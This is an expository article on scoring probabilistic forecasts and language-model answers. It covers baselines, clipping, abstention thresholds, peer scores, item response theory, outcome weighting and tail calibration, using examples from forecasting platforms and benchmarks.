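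If she does this for ten similar patients and four of them are sick, her money grows by a factor of 4⁴ × (2/3)⁶, or about 22. This is 4.5 doublings, or 0.45 bits per patient. If she divided her money according to the baseline, she would always get back exactly what she staked. If she put nothing on the outcome that happened, she would lose everything and have no money left for later bets.

Good similarly interpreted his scores as fair fees, meaning the price at which buying a bet has an expected profit of zero. Hope and Korb treat the classifier as the bookmaker instead of the bettor. A bookmaker has to offer odds on every outcome and take bets for and against each, so he depends on the quality of all his probabilities, including those for outcomes that don't happen.

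### Infinite penalties

Many testers are reluctant to use a score that can reach minus infinity, since one probability rounded down to zero could cancel thousands of good answers. The penalty is also large for probabilities well above zero. Monash University's *Footy tipping for fence sitters* warns tippers that more extreme tips bring diminishing returns and growing penalties. Raising a tip from 90% to 99% adds 0.14 bits if the team wins and subtracts 3.3 if it loses, so it raises the average score only for someone who would be right more than 96% of the time.

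The usual solution is clipping, which treats any probability below a floor as the floor and any probability above a ceiling as the ceiling. For yes-or-no questions, clipping doesn't reward lying, but it removes the reason to distinguish between probabilities beyond those limits. With a floor of 1%, a forecaster who says "one in 200" gets the same score as one who says "one in a million", which is a serious loss for anyone studying rare events.

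The floor also affects the results. If a model gives a 0% chance to an event with a 10% baseline, and the event happens, a floor of 1% limits the loss to 3.3 bits, while a floor of one in a million allows a loss of 16.6 bits. At 0.45 bits per good forecast, the model needs about seven good forecasts to make up for the smaller loss and 37 for the larger one. A floor above the baseline is worse because it rewards the mistake. With a floor of 1% and a baseline of 0.1%, a forecaster who calls an event impossible gains 3.3 bits when it happens, because the floor raises the forecast to ten times the baseline. The floor should be well below the smallest baseline in the test, and testers should publish it with the scores.

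### Choosing the baseline

The score is proper for any baseline the forecaster can't influence, but its size depends heavily on which baseline the tester picks. If the doctor's patients came from a specialist clinic where 30% have the disease, her honest 40% would be worth an average of 0.03 bits instead of 0.45. Changing the baseline shifts the scores of all models that answer the same questions by the same amount, but a reader who doesn't know the baseline can't learn much from a score in bits.

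Hope and Korb note that a tester can set the baseline subjectively. They had no better-informed baseline, so they used the class frequencies in their data, starting each count at 0.5 so that no class would get a probability of zero. The starting count matters for rare classes. If none of 50 patients is sick, starting at 0.5 gives the disease a baseline of about 1%, while starting at 1 gives it about 2%. A correct diagnosis of the disease is therefore worth about one bit more when the counts start at 0.5.

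### Answers without probabilities

A chatbot usually answers a question without saying how confident it is. If a tester treated each answer as a claim of 100% certainty, every model would score minus infinity at its first mistake. Some testers have therefore looked for ways to grade confidence without requiring the model to state a number.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues argued that accuracy encourages models to make things up. "I don't know" scores zero, and so does a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing. They proposed penalizing errors and telling the model the penalty in advance. In the version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a tester picks a confidence threshold t and scores each response as follows:

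correct = 1, "I don't know" = 0, wrong = −t / (1 − t)

At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

Four leading models of late 2025 answered 4,326 factual questions, with and without a simple precaution in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The precaution lowered every model's accuracy; Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 71% to 61%. When the models were told they would lose 1 point per error, the precaution raised every model's score, and Gemini's went from 0.46 to 0.55. Without the precaution, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to abstain every time.

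Threshold scores are closely related to the scores for probabilities. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, notes that proper scoring rules are mixtures of them. Suppose a model answers whenever its confidence p exceeds the threshold, and rescale the points as in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), so that a correct answer earns 1 − t and an error costs t. Averaging over all thresholds from 0% to 100% then gives:

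average score = ½ × (c − (p − c)²)

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The squared term is the Brier score. Testing at many thresholds can therefore reveal much of what a stated probability would, provided the model really does adjust to the threshold.

Small models may not abstain more as the threshold rises. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the wording rather than the stakes. The larger models in the *Nature* study did abstain more as the threshold rose. A tester can also ask for a confidence level and apply the threshold afterwards.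 *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) measured how much models lose by not following their own stated confidence in this way.

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposed using the probabilities that a model assigns internally to each option, including "I don't know". The Distributional Correctness Score in its default form is:

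(probability of the correct answer − probability of all wrong answers) × (1 − probability of "I don't know")

Two models that each assign 40% probability to the correct answer can get different scores. One that puts 59% on wrong answers and 1% on "I don't know" scores −0.19, while one that puts 21% on wrong answers and 39% on "I don't know" scores +0.12. Burns scored six small models on 12 benchmarks, and on half of the benchmarks every model scored below zero. The highest score was 0.19, by a model that got 68% of the same questions right.

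Like Kononenko and Bratko's score, this one rewards overstating confidence. A model that is 60% sure of one of two answers has an expected score of 0.04 if it reports 60% and 40%, but 0.20 if it claims certainty. Burns says the score is deliberately not proper, because benchmark questions have fixed answers and the aim is to reward trustworthy behavior rather than calibrated probabilities. But whether the doctor's patient has the disease is also fixed, and a user still needs to know whether an answer is 60% or 99% likely to be right.

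None of these scores has a baseline, so they measure whether a model's confidence is justified but not whether its correct answers are unusual. A correct answer given with 90% confidence gets the same credit whether it names the capital of France or states a fact that only one reference model in 50 would get right. These scores can also suppress early warnings. At a threshold of 75%, a model that assigns a 40% chance to disease should abstain, since neither "sick" nor "healthy" is likely enough, and the patient isn't told that her risk is four times the normal one.

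In betting terms, a 75% threshold gives every question the odds that would be fair for an answer with a 75% baseline. A tester could instead set the odds separately for each question. With a baseline of b, a correct answer would earn (1 − b) / b points, a wrong one would lose 1 point, and abstaining would earn nothing. Answering would raise the model's expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeded the baseline, and surprising correct answers would earn more. The tester would need a baseline for every question, perhaps from how often an older model gets it right. The scores would be very noisy, because a correct answer with a baseline of 1% would earn 99 points, so one lucky guess could decide a short test.

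## When does scoring against a baseline change the ranking?

The information score, which gives credit for improving on a baseline, ranks models in the same order as it would without the baseline, provided all the models answer the same questions. The order changes only if the tester uses a different scoring rule, gives some questions more weight than others, or asks what each forecast adds when combined with the baseline.

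### Why subtraction preserves the order

Let S₁ and S₂ be two models' average scores on a set of questions, and let B be the baseline's average score on the same questions. Measured against the baseline, the models score S₁ − B and S₂ − B. The gap between them is:

(S₁ − B) − (S₂ − B) = S₁ − S₂

Subtracting a baseline's score doesn't change the gap between two forecasters scored on the same events, whatever the baseline or scoring rule. For example, the information score, log₂(r / b), equals log₂(r) − log₂(b), the forecaster's log score minus the baseline's. Suppose one forecaster gives a tornado a 28% chance, another gives it 2%, and the tornado occurs. Against Finley's base rate of 1.8%, they earn 3.9 and 0.1 bits, a gap of 3.8. Their plain log scores, −1.8 and −5.6, have the same gap. The log score already rewards a forecaster for giving a rare event a higher probability than her rivals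 did.

Gilbert's correction changed the order, putting Finley above the forecaster who always said "no tornado". Gilbert subtracted chance hits, which depended on how often each forecaster said "tornado", so the deduction differed between forecasters. A baseline in the sense used here, however, is the same for everyone.

The forecasting platform Metaculus uses the other forecasters as the baseline. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the peer score on a question as:

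peer score = 100 × (ln p − average of ln p over all the other forecasters)

Here p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Each forecaster is compared with a slightly different group, since nobody is compared with herself, but this doesn't affect the order either. With n forecasters on the question, the formula can be rearranged into:

peer score = 100 × n / (n − 1) × (own log score − average log score of all n forecasters)

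On each question, the same average is subtracted from everyone's log score, and the results are all multiplied by the same number. For example, if three forecasters have log scores of −1, 1 and 2, subtracting their average of 2/3 and multiplying by 1.5 gives −2.5, 0.5 and 2, which are then multiplied by 100. (Log scores can be positive on questions with a numerical answer.) If the same people answer every question, the totals rank them exactly as their log scores do.

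Some other ways of presenting scores also preserve the ranking. The Brier skill score divides each forecaster's average Brier score by the same number, the baseline's average, and subtracts the result from 1. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* introduced the Brier Index, which converts the Brier score to a scale from 0 to 100%. A lower Brier score always gives a higher index.

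The baseline is still useful because it gives the score a meaningful zero, as it did for Finley's Brier score. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* that an event may be very uncertain a week ahead and nearly settled a few hours before it is due, so a model's Brier score can improve without any gain in skill. Their benchmark, Prophet Arena, takes questions from the prediction market Kalshi and reports the market's score next to the models' scores. *Foresight Arena* (2026) describes a benchmark that directly reports the difference between a model's score and the market's. It predicts that this difference will be only about 0.01 to 0.03 Brier points, because prices in busy markets are already well calibrated.

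### When models answer different questions

The proof that subtracting a baseline preserves the ranking requires everyone to answer the same questions. Suppose one forecaster answers easy questions, where the market's Brier score is 0.02, and scores 0.03. Another answers hard questions, where the market scores 0.25, and scores 0.20. The first has the better (lower) Brier score, but only the second beat the market. Subtracting the market's score reverses their order because it corrects for the difficulty of the questions they chose.

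Testers can make that correction without a market. A two-way fixed-effects model treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + forecaster's skill + question's easiness + noise

One way to adjust for difficulty is to estimate each forecaster's skill and each question's easiness together, using questions that several forecasters answered. If a tester subtracts the market's score on a question from every forecaster's score on it, the estimate of that question's easiness falls by the same amount, and the skill estimates stay the same. Subtracting a baseline therefore doesn't change the ranking when the tester adjusts for difficulty this way.

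*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by developers of forecasting systems at Vaticinus Research, states both results and checks them on data from ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly asks language models about future events. In each of 25 rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, ranking the models by their improvement on the market gave the same order as ranking them by Brier score. The algebra guarantees this when all the models answer the same questions, so the check mainly confirms that models on a real leaderboard do so.

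The human forecasters in the data answered different questions. One superforecaster ranked 15th of 23 by Brier score, with 0.100, but first by raw improvement on the market, because the market scored a worse 0.171 on the questions that person answered. The overall correlation between the two rankings was 0.36, but they were identical after the difficulty adjustment.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) explains that ForecastBench adjusts for question difficulty in two ways. For questions generated from data series such as inflation rates, it uses the two-way model. For questions from prediction markets, it uses the market's Brier score as the measure of difficulty. Any such adjustment becomes less reliable when forecasters have few questions in common. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, shared no questions with the superforecasters who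 took part in July 2024, so the comparison between them depends entirely on models that came in between.

According to Metaculus, its tournaments add up peer scores and give zero for a skipped question. Zero is also the average peer score on any question, so a forecaster who can beat the average gives up points by skipping, while one who expects to do worse avoids losing them.

### A different scoring rule

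Proper scoring rules all reward honest forecasts, but they do not give equal weight to skill on common and rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 questions that are coin flips and 50 about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who states the base rate gets an expected Brier score of 0.25 on the coin flips and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 on the rare events.

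One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips. Her average Brier score is (0.25 + 0) / 2 = 0.125. Another knows nothing about the rare events, where he scores 0.0475, but has some skill on the coin flips, where he lowers his score from 0.25 to 0.15. His average is (0.15 + 0.0475) / 2, or about 0.10. Lower is better, so he ranks above her despite having only modest skill on the coin flips.

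The log score makes them nearly equal. In natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits), stating 5% for the rare events has an expected penalty of:

−0.05 × ln(0.05) − 0.95 × ln(0.95) = 0.20 nats

Perfect foresight removes the whole penalty, so she gains 0.20 nats per rare-event question. If he is calibrated and always says either 82% or 18%, his Brier score is 0.15 and his penalty on the coin flips falls from 0.69 nats to 0.48, a gain of 0.22. His gain is still larger than hers, but by less than 10%, whereas his Brier gain was more than twice hers. The result depends somewhat on how he reached 0.15. If he knew the outcome of 40% of the coin flips and said 50% on the rest, his Brier score would be the same but his gain would be 0.28 nats.

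With rarer events the two rules can disagree about who is better. The most that anyone can gain over the base rate is the base rate's own expected penalty, which shrinks faster under the Brier score:

| Base rate | Largest possible Brier gain | Largest possible log gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.20 |
| 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.031 |

The Brier score and the log score can rank the same two skills differently. One skill is perfect foresight of events with a 0.5% base rate, and the other is telling 60% chances from 40% chances on what look like coin flips. The second skill is worth 0.01 Brier points per question, twice as much as the first, but only 0.020 nats on the log score, about two thirds as much. A tester who cares about rare events therefore has a reason to choose the log score. Metaculus says it uses the log score because it wants to forecast "consequential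 tail events". It limits the penalty for confident mistakes by keeping yes-or-no forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

Ranking forecasters by calibration alone can favor one who never departs from the baseline. In another example from Paleka and colleagues, 100 cardinals enter a conclave and one will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. She is less well calibrated, because one in five of the front-runners won instead of one in ten. But her forecasts are more informative, and they get better Brier and log scores.

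A score can also use a baseline as a threshold. Yang and colleagues calculate the return from betting one dollar on "yes" if the model's probability is above the market price, and on "no" otherwise. Suppose an event has a 60% chance, the market price implies 50%, and two models forecast 45% and 90%. The first model has the better expected Brier score, 0.26 against 0.33, but it bets "no" and gets back 80 cents per dollar on average, while the second bets "yes" and gets back $1.20. The return doesn't depend on how far the forecast is from the price, so a forecast of 90% earns the same as an accurate 60%. In Prophet Arena, GPT-4o came 16th by Brier score and second by return, but the returns had such wide margins of error that luck could explain much of the difference.

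Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration. If a model leads on only one of them, its lead may depend on how that measure treats rare events.

### Weights fixed in advance

Multiplying a question's score by a weight can change the order, because it enlarges the gaps between models on that question. The weighted score stays proper if forecasters can't influence the weights and the tester fixes them before anyone knows the outcomes. If honesty is a forecaster's best strategy on a question, it is still the best strategy when that question counts five times. This argument fails if the weight depends on the outcome, for example if a question counts for more only when the rare event happens.

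In the example with 50 coin flips and 50 rare events, a tester who knows the base rates could weight each rare-event question by 0.25 / 0.0475, or about 5.3, so that forecasting the base rate gets the same average penalty on both kinds of question. Predicting the rare events perfectly would then gain 0.25 points per question, compared with 0.10 for modest skill on the coin flips, and the Brier ranking would reverse.

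The betting odds suggested earlier for answers without probabilities also work as weights. Each answer scores c / b − 1, where b is the baseline and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For models that answer every question, this is accuracy with each question weighted by 1 / b, minus a constant.

Many leaderboards already use weights, usually for reasons unrelated to surprise. A single event in Prophet Arena, such as a basketball championship, can have a separate yes-or-no question for every team, and the average event in the 2025 data had 53 questions. Yang and colleagues divide each question's weight by the number of questions in its event, so each event counts equally. Metaculus lowers the weight of strongly correlated questions in a tournament. Its baseline score also divides the log score on a multiple-choice question by the logarithm of the number of options, so the same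 gap in log score counts a third as much with eight options as with two.

### Item response theory

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates how much each question reveals about ability. In its common two-parameter form:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

Here θ is the model's ability. The question's difficulty, d, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Its discrimination, a, measures how sharply that chance rises with ability. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives an example of a question with a discrimination of about 2.45. A model half a unit below that question's difficulty would get it right 23% of the time, and a model half a unit above it would do so 77% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.5, the figures would be 44% and 56%.

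A tester estimates all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together by finding the values that make the observed answers most likely. This assumes that, for a model of known ability, success on one question doesn't change the probability of success on another. According to the same paper, the assumption can fail even when a model has no memory of earlier questions, because two questions may depend on the same additional skill.

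Difficulty has no effect on the order if all the models answer the same questions. In the two-parameter form, a model's estimated ability depends on its answers only through one sum:

total = sum of a over the questions it answered correctly

Discrimination therefore acts as a weight, and difficulty drops out, much as the baseline did. A model that solves a very hard question and misses an easy one gets the same ability estimate as a model that does the reverse, provided the two questions discriminate equally well. If all questions have the same discrimination, the ranking matches that of plain accuracy.

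A question can therefore discriminate well between models even if a correct answer is not very surprising. If the better half of the models answer a question correctly and the worse half do not, it discriminates extremely well, but a correct answer has a surprisal of only one bit when the baseline is the share of models that got it right. If only one model in 50 answers correctly, the surprisal is 5.6 bits, but the question provides almost no information about ability if that model guessed.

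Discrimination can be negative, meaning that better systems are more likely to get the question wrong. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) recommends checking for such questions. The answer key may be wrong, but it could also be that the obvious answer is wrong and stronger models have learned it more thoroughly. In the sum above, a correct answer to such a question lowers a model's estimated ability, so a tester who uses this method could penalize the answers that a surprise-based score is meant to reward.

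Adaptive tests use the estimates to choose the next question. *Psychometric-Based Evaluation for Theorem Proving with Large Language Models* (2025) gives harder theorems to models that have already proved difficult ones. It also argues that harder theorems should earn more credit, so its scores reflect both difficulty and discrimination. In the two-parameter form, the information a question provides about a model's ability is a² × P × (1 − P), where a is the question's discrimination and P is the model's chance of answering correctly. For a given a, this is highest when P is 50% and only about a thirteenth as high when P is 2%, so an efficient adaptive test will mostly avoid questions on which success would be very surprising.

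Forecasting needs a version of item response theory that handles probabilities. *An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) combines the theory with proper scoring rules and applies it to geopolitical forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. Prophet Arena's *PM-RANK Documentation* lists such a model as an option in its ranking toolkit. According to Vaticinus Research, Prophet Arena uses the model to give less weight to questions that do little to distinguish strong forecasters from weak ones. But a question can distinguish them well even when the market price already reflects everything the best forecasters know.

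These weights also come from the results, so adding new models can change the weights and reorder the old models. A tester can avoid this by estimating the weights on earlier models and then freezing them.

### What a forecast adds to the baseline

Someone who can already see the market price may want to know whether combining it with a model's forecast would improve on the price alone. A model can forecast worse than the market and still help. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found this in *AIA Forecaster* when they combined their system's forecasts with market prices.

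Incremental log-likelihood measures this contribution. The tester first converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and fits a logistic regression that predicts the outcomes from the market's log-odds alone. The next step is to fit another regression that also includes the model's log-odds. The measure is the improvement in fit per question:

incremental log-likelihood = (log-likelihood with market and model − log-likelihood with market alone) / number of questions

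Suppose a market forecasts a set of even-odds questions using a clue that is right 80% of the time, and a model uses a separate clue that is right 70% of the time, each giving its answer the matching probability. The market's expected Brier score is 0.16 and the model's is 0.21, so a second model that simply copies the market would rank above the first. But the first model's clue adds information to the market's forecast. When the two clues agree, the combined probability is 90%, and when they disagree, it is 63% in the market's favor. Combining them lowers the Brier score to 0.14, and the incremental log-likelihood is about 0.05 nats. The copying model's incremental log-likelihood is zero, so the first model ranks higher on that measure.

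The measure doesn't test whether the model's own probabilities are accurate, because the regression rescales them. The first model would get the same result if it gave 99% wherever it now gives 70%, and 1% wherever it now gives 30%. Swapping its 70% and 30% forecasts wouldn't change the result either, since the regression would reverse them. Testers therefore need to report a proper score as well.

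Incremental log-likelihood is also too noisy to rank individual models. Adding even a worthless forecast to the regression improves the fit to past data. With N questions, the expected improvement is 1 / (2N), or 0.002 nats for 250 questions and 0.01 for 50. Vaticinus Research subtracts this amount, which corrects the average but leaves the random variation. To measure the noise, it repeatedly split the questions in half at random and compared the rankings from the two halves. Across the 25 ForecastBench rounds, the average correlation was 0.87 for the Brier score and only 0.09 for incremental log-likelihood.

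The measure could still be useful despite that low figure. If the models all add about the same amount to the market, no measure of what they add could rank them reliably. Vaticinus Research uses the measure only to compare large groups of forecasts, where much of the noise averages out.

### The case for plain accuracy

Accuracy is easy to explain and needs neither probabilities nor a baseline, so there is no baseline for anyone to dispute or manipulate. It also has low variance, because every question contributes equally. Weights sacrifice some of that precision. If the random error is about equally large on every question, a weighted test is as precise as an unweighted one with this many questions:

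effective number of questions = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have surprising answers, and a tester gives each of them a weight of 19 so that together they count as much as the other 950. The sum of the weights is 950 + 50 × 19 = 1,900, and the sum of their squares is 950 + 50 × 361 = 19,000. The effective number of questions is 1,900² / 19,000 = 190. For a model that is right about 80% of the time, the 95% margin of error grows from about 2.5 percentage points to 5.7.

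Whether the weighting is worthwhile depends on where the models differ. If one model is 4 points better than another on every kind of question, 1,000 equally weighted questions will probably reveal the gap, but the weighted test could easily miss it. If the models differ only on the 50 surprising questions, by 20 points, the gap in plain accuracy is 1 point, well within the noise. The weighted gap is 10 points, more than twice its standard error of about 4.

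For a tester who can write new questions, including equal numbers of ordinary and surprising ones is better than weighting. A test with 500 of each gives the two kinds equal influence without weights and keeps the precision of all 1,000 questions.

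## Why not judge models only on rare events?

Scoring models only on the occasions when a rare event happened rewards those that always predict one and makes skilled forecasters look incompetent. A tester might still go this far beyond a balanced test because those occasions matter most, and the public often judges forecasters the same way. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Lerch and colleagues, who recount the case, call the problem the forecaster's dilemma.

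### The extremist forecast

Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the dilemma with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part, with a variance of 1/3, and random noise, with a variance of 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and reports it. The "extremist" knows it too, but adds 2.5 to every forecast. A third forecaster knows nothing and always says zero, the long-run average. The table shows their mean squared errors, where lower is better:

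| Forecast | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always zero | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist has by far the worst record overall and the best record on the highest outcomes. Those outcomes average about 2.1, and most of them got so high partly by luck. On average only a third of each was predictable, so the perfect forecast is about 0.7, or 1.4 too low. The extremist forecasts about 3.2, or 1.1 too high. His forecasts are the perfect ones plus a constant, so he knows nothing extra about when high outcomes will come.

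The problem is worst when outcomes are hard to predict. With very little noise, the perfect forecast would be close to even the high outcomes, and adding 2.5 would make it less accurate. Earthquakes and recessions are among the least predictable events that people want forecast.

The dilemma also appears in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of the US economy from 1985 to 2011. Over all quarters, a model whose parameters could change over time forecast growth better than a simpler one with fixed parameters, but the simpler model did better in the weakest tenth of quarters. In quarters of high inflation alone, all four models seemed to forecast inflation better four quarters ahead than in the current quarter, which is implausible.

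### Why weighting by outcome rewards exaggeration

A less drastic approach keeps all the cases but counts those in which the rare event happened more heavily. Suppose a tester multiplies the log score by w₁ if the event happens and by w₀ if it does not. A forecaster who believes the chance is q and reports r expects:

expected score = w₁ × q × log r + w₀ × (1 − q) × log(1 − r)

As r rises, this changes in proportion to w₁q / r − w₀(1 − q) / (1 − r). Setting that to zero gives:

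best report = w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q))

With equal weights, a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting q, the probability she believes. With unequal weights, she does best by multiplying her odds by w₁ / w₀ before reporting them. The same formula holds for the Brier score. Scoring only the cases in which the event happened sets w₀, the weight on the other cases, to zero, so anyone who thinks the event is possible at all does best by reporting 100%.

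Weighting each outcome by the inverse of its base rate rewards forecasters for exaggerating the chance of rare events, though it may look fairer because it gives events and non-events equal influence. If the base rate is 5%, w₁ is 1 / 0.05 = 20 and w₀ is 1 / 0.95 = 1.05, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by multiplying the odds she believes by 19. That means reporting 50% if she believes 5%, and 16% if she believes 1%. If she believes 5%, her expected weighted score is −4.4 bits for reporting 5% and −2 bits for reporting 50%.

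Neither the information score nor weights fixed in advance create this incentive to exaggerate.

Balancing a test by outcome creates the same distortion. If a tester picks 500 occasions with a tornado and 500 without, the chance of a tornado within the test is 50%, and a model that correctly forecasts a 2% chance on an ordinary day will look badly calibrated. The tester can avoid this by balancing on something known beforehand, such as the season, or by adjusting the forecasts' odds for the test's higher rate of tornadoes.

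### Picking the most underrated answer

Models that must give a single answer face a similar incentive. Suppose a tester pays 1 / b points for a correct answer, where b is that answer's baseline probability, and nothing for a wrong one. If the model believes an answer has a chance q of being right, it expects q / b points for choosing it. The best choice is therefore the answer whose probability the baseline most underrates, even if that answer is probably wrong. For example, suppose a model has to name one of four possible diagnoses:

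| Diagnosis | Baseline | Model's belief | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 75% | 1.07 |
| B | 20% | 14% | 0.70 |
| C | 8% | 6% | 0.75 |
| D | 2% | 5% | 2.50 |

The model's best choice is D, although it assigns D a 5% chance of being right and A a 75% chance. The betting odds suggested earlier deduct a point from every result, which doesn't change the best choice. Those odds are therefore risky whenever a model can estimate the baseline, for instance by guessing how an older model would answer. It is safer to ask for a probability for every option and use the information score. If the tester wants only one answer, they can give the question a weight that doesn't depend on which option is correct.

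### Playing to win

Ryan Kupyn used nearly the same ratio to win a forecasting contest. Astral Codex Ten's *Who predicted 2022* (2023), a blog post by the contest's organizer, reports that 508 people gave probabilities for 71 events. Kupyn estimated his chance of winning as the probability that his predictions would be accurate divided by the number of competitors with similar predictions. He thought the others were underrating the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine, which would also affect inflation and asset prices, so he raised his probabilities for all of these outcomes. He expected to do much worse than average if Russia did not invade, but for him "last place was no worse than second".

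The contest used the log score, which is proper, but entrants were competing for a place at the top, which favors a high but unreliable score over a good, steady one. The entrant who came eighth said he was deliberately overconfident to maximize his chance of winning.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021) measured this incentive by simulation in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. They gave one forecaster perfect knowledge of the probabilities and entered her in a five-question tournament against 30 others. When she was honest, she finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting her forecast on one question raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. The two higher figures are the best results from a search over many distortions, so they probably overstate the gain a little. The incentive to distort a single question was much weaker in tournaments with ten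 or more questions.

Sempere and Lawsen also found an outcome-dependent weight in the score used by the platform Good Judgment Open, which averaged a forecaster's daily scores over the time a question was open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks from now. Otherwise, the question stays open for a year and resolves as "no". If the event happens, the first two weeks of forecasts determine the whole score, so w₁ is 1. If it doesn't, they count for 2 weeks in 52, so w₀ is 0.038. The formula above gives 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.038), so a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% should start by reporting 74%. On a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, the crowd's early probabilities looked too high, though Sempere and Lawsen doubt that anyone was exploiting the rule deliberately.

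Longer tests reduce the incentive to gamble only if the outcomes are largely independent. Paleka and colleagues give an example in which a hidden coin toss decides whether every question in a test has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of "yes". One forecaster always says 67%, another always says 33%, and an honest one says 50%. The forecaster who guessed the toss correctly gets an average log score (using natural logarithms) of −0.64, the honest one −0.69 and the one who guessed wrong −0.87. Each gambler's expected score is −0.75, which is worse than the honest forecaster's, but in a long test one of the gamblers will almost certainly finish first. A US presidential election could similarly affect the answers to hundreds of questions about the following year.

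This can affect a leaderboard even if nobody cheats. If many models lean toward different outcomes, the top one may simply have leaned toward those that happened. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, questioned the assumption that the winner of a large tournament is likely to be one of its best forecasters. Paleka and colleagues suggested testing models over several periods with different starting dates, so that a single election or pandemic doesn't decide every result. They were unsure whether current language models gamble in this way, because the models' forecasts are often inconsistent with one another.

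### Choosing cases before the outcome is known

Testers can still concentrate on dangerous situations if they choose them using information that was available beforehand. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, illustrates this with a supermarket that forecasts the sales of thousands of items. Grouping the items by how many units they sold makes even good forecasts look biased. Forecasts for the day's best sellers will usually have been too low, because many of those items sold unusually well by chance. Forecasts for items that sold nothing can only err by being too high, since no forecast can be below zero. A fair check groups items by forecast instead. Among all the items forecast to sell ten units, average sales should be about ten.

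For tornadoes, a tester could select every occasion when the baseline gave at least a 10% chance of one, and score all the forecasts for those occasions, including those when no tornado occurred. Always predicting a tornado would then lower a model's score. To compare two models, it is best to select the occasions using a shared baseline, because if a model's own forecasts determined the selection, it could influence which cases counted.

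### Threshold-weighted scores

Another solution is to weight parts of the forecast instead of the outcomes. When the forecast concerns a quantity such as temperature, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) treats it as a yes-or-no forecast at every possible threshold and adds up the Brier scores. The threshold-weighted version gives some thresholds more weight than others:

threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

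Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or lower, y is the actual outcome, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome was z or lower and 0 otherwise. Setting w(z) to 1 from 40°C upward and to 0 below that makes the score use only the forecast's probabilities for extreme heat. The score remains proper and still counts cool days because the weight depends on the threshold z, not on the outcome y.

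Suppose forecasts are scored at only three thresholds, 40, 41 and 42°C. A cautious forecaster gives chances of 10%, 4% and 1% of exceeding them, and an alarmist gives 90%, 80% and 70%. On a day that reaches 41.5°C, the cautious forecaster's penalty is 0.9² + 0.96² + 0.01² = 1.73, while the alarmist's is 0.54. On a day that reaches 38°C, their penalties are 0.01 and 1.94. Someone who looked only at the hot day would prefer the alarmist, but over ten days with one hot day, the penalties total 1.8 for the cautious forecaster and 18 for the alarmist.

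In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, with the threshold set at the top 5% of outcomes, the perfect forecast scores 0.018, the forecast that ignores the predictable part scores 0.019, and the extremist scores 0.575. These scores put the forecasts back in the right order, but the first two are so close that a short test could easily miss the difference.

Threshold weighting has other drawbacks. If no outcome in the test exceeds the threshold, the forecast that gave extremes the lowest probability gets the best score, even if that probability was far too low. In the simulations, statistical tests based on weighted scores did not consistently identify the better forecast more often than tests based on ordinary scores, and the ordinary log score often did just as well. Weighted scores are therefore more useful for finding where a model is good or bad than for getting more evidence out of a small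 sample.

### Tail calibration and its limits

Tests of tail calibration check whether a model's probabilities for extremes can be trusted. The simplest, the occurrence ratio, divides the number of extremes that happened by the number the forecasts implied. If a model gives a 1% chance of record heat on each of 1,000 days, about ten records should occur. If 15 do, the ratio is 1.5 and the model underestimates the risk. A second test checks whether the forecasts are right about severity. For each record, the tester takes the part of the forecast above the old record and calculates what share of its probability lay below the actual temperature. If the forecasts are right, these shares will be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

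As with ordinary calibration, repeating a correct base rate is enough to pass the first test, so testers need a proper score as well.

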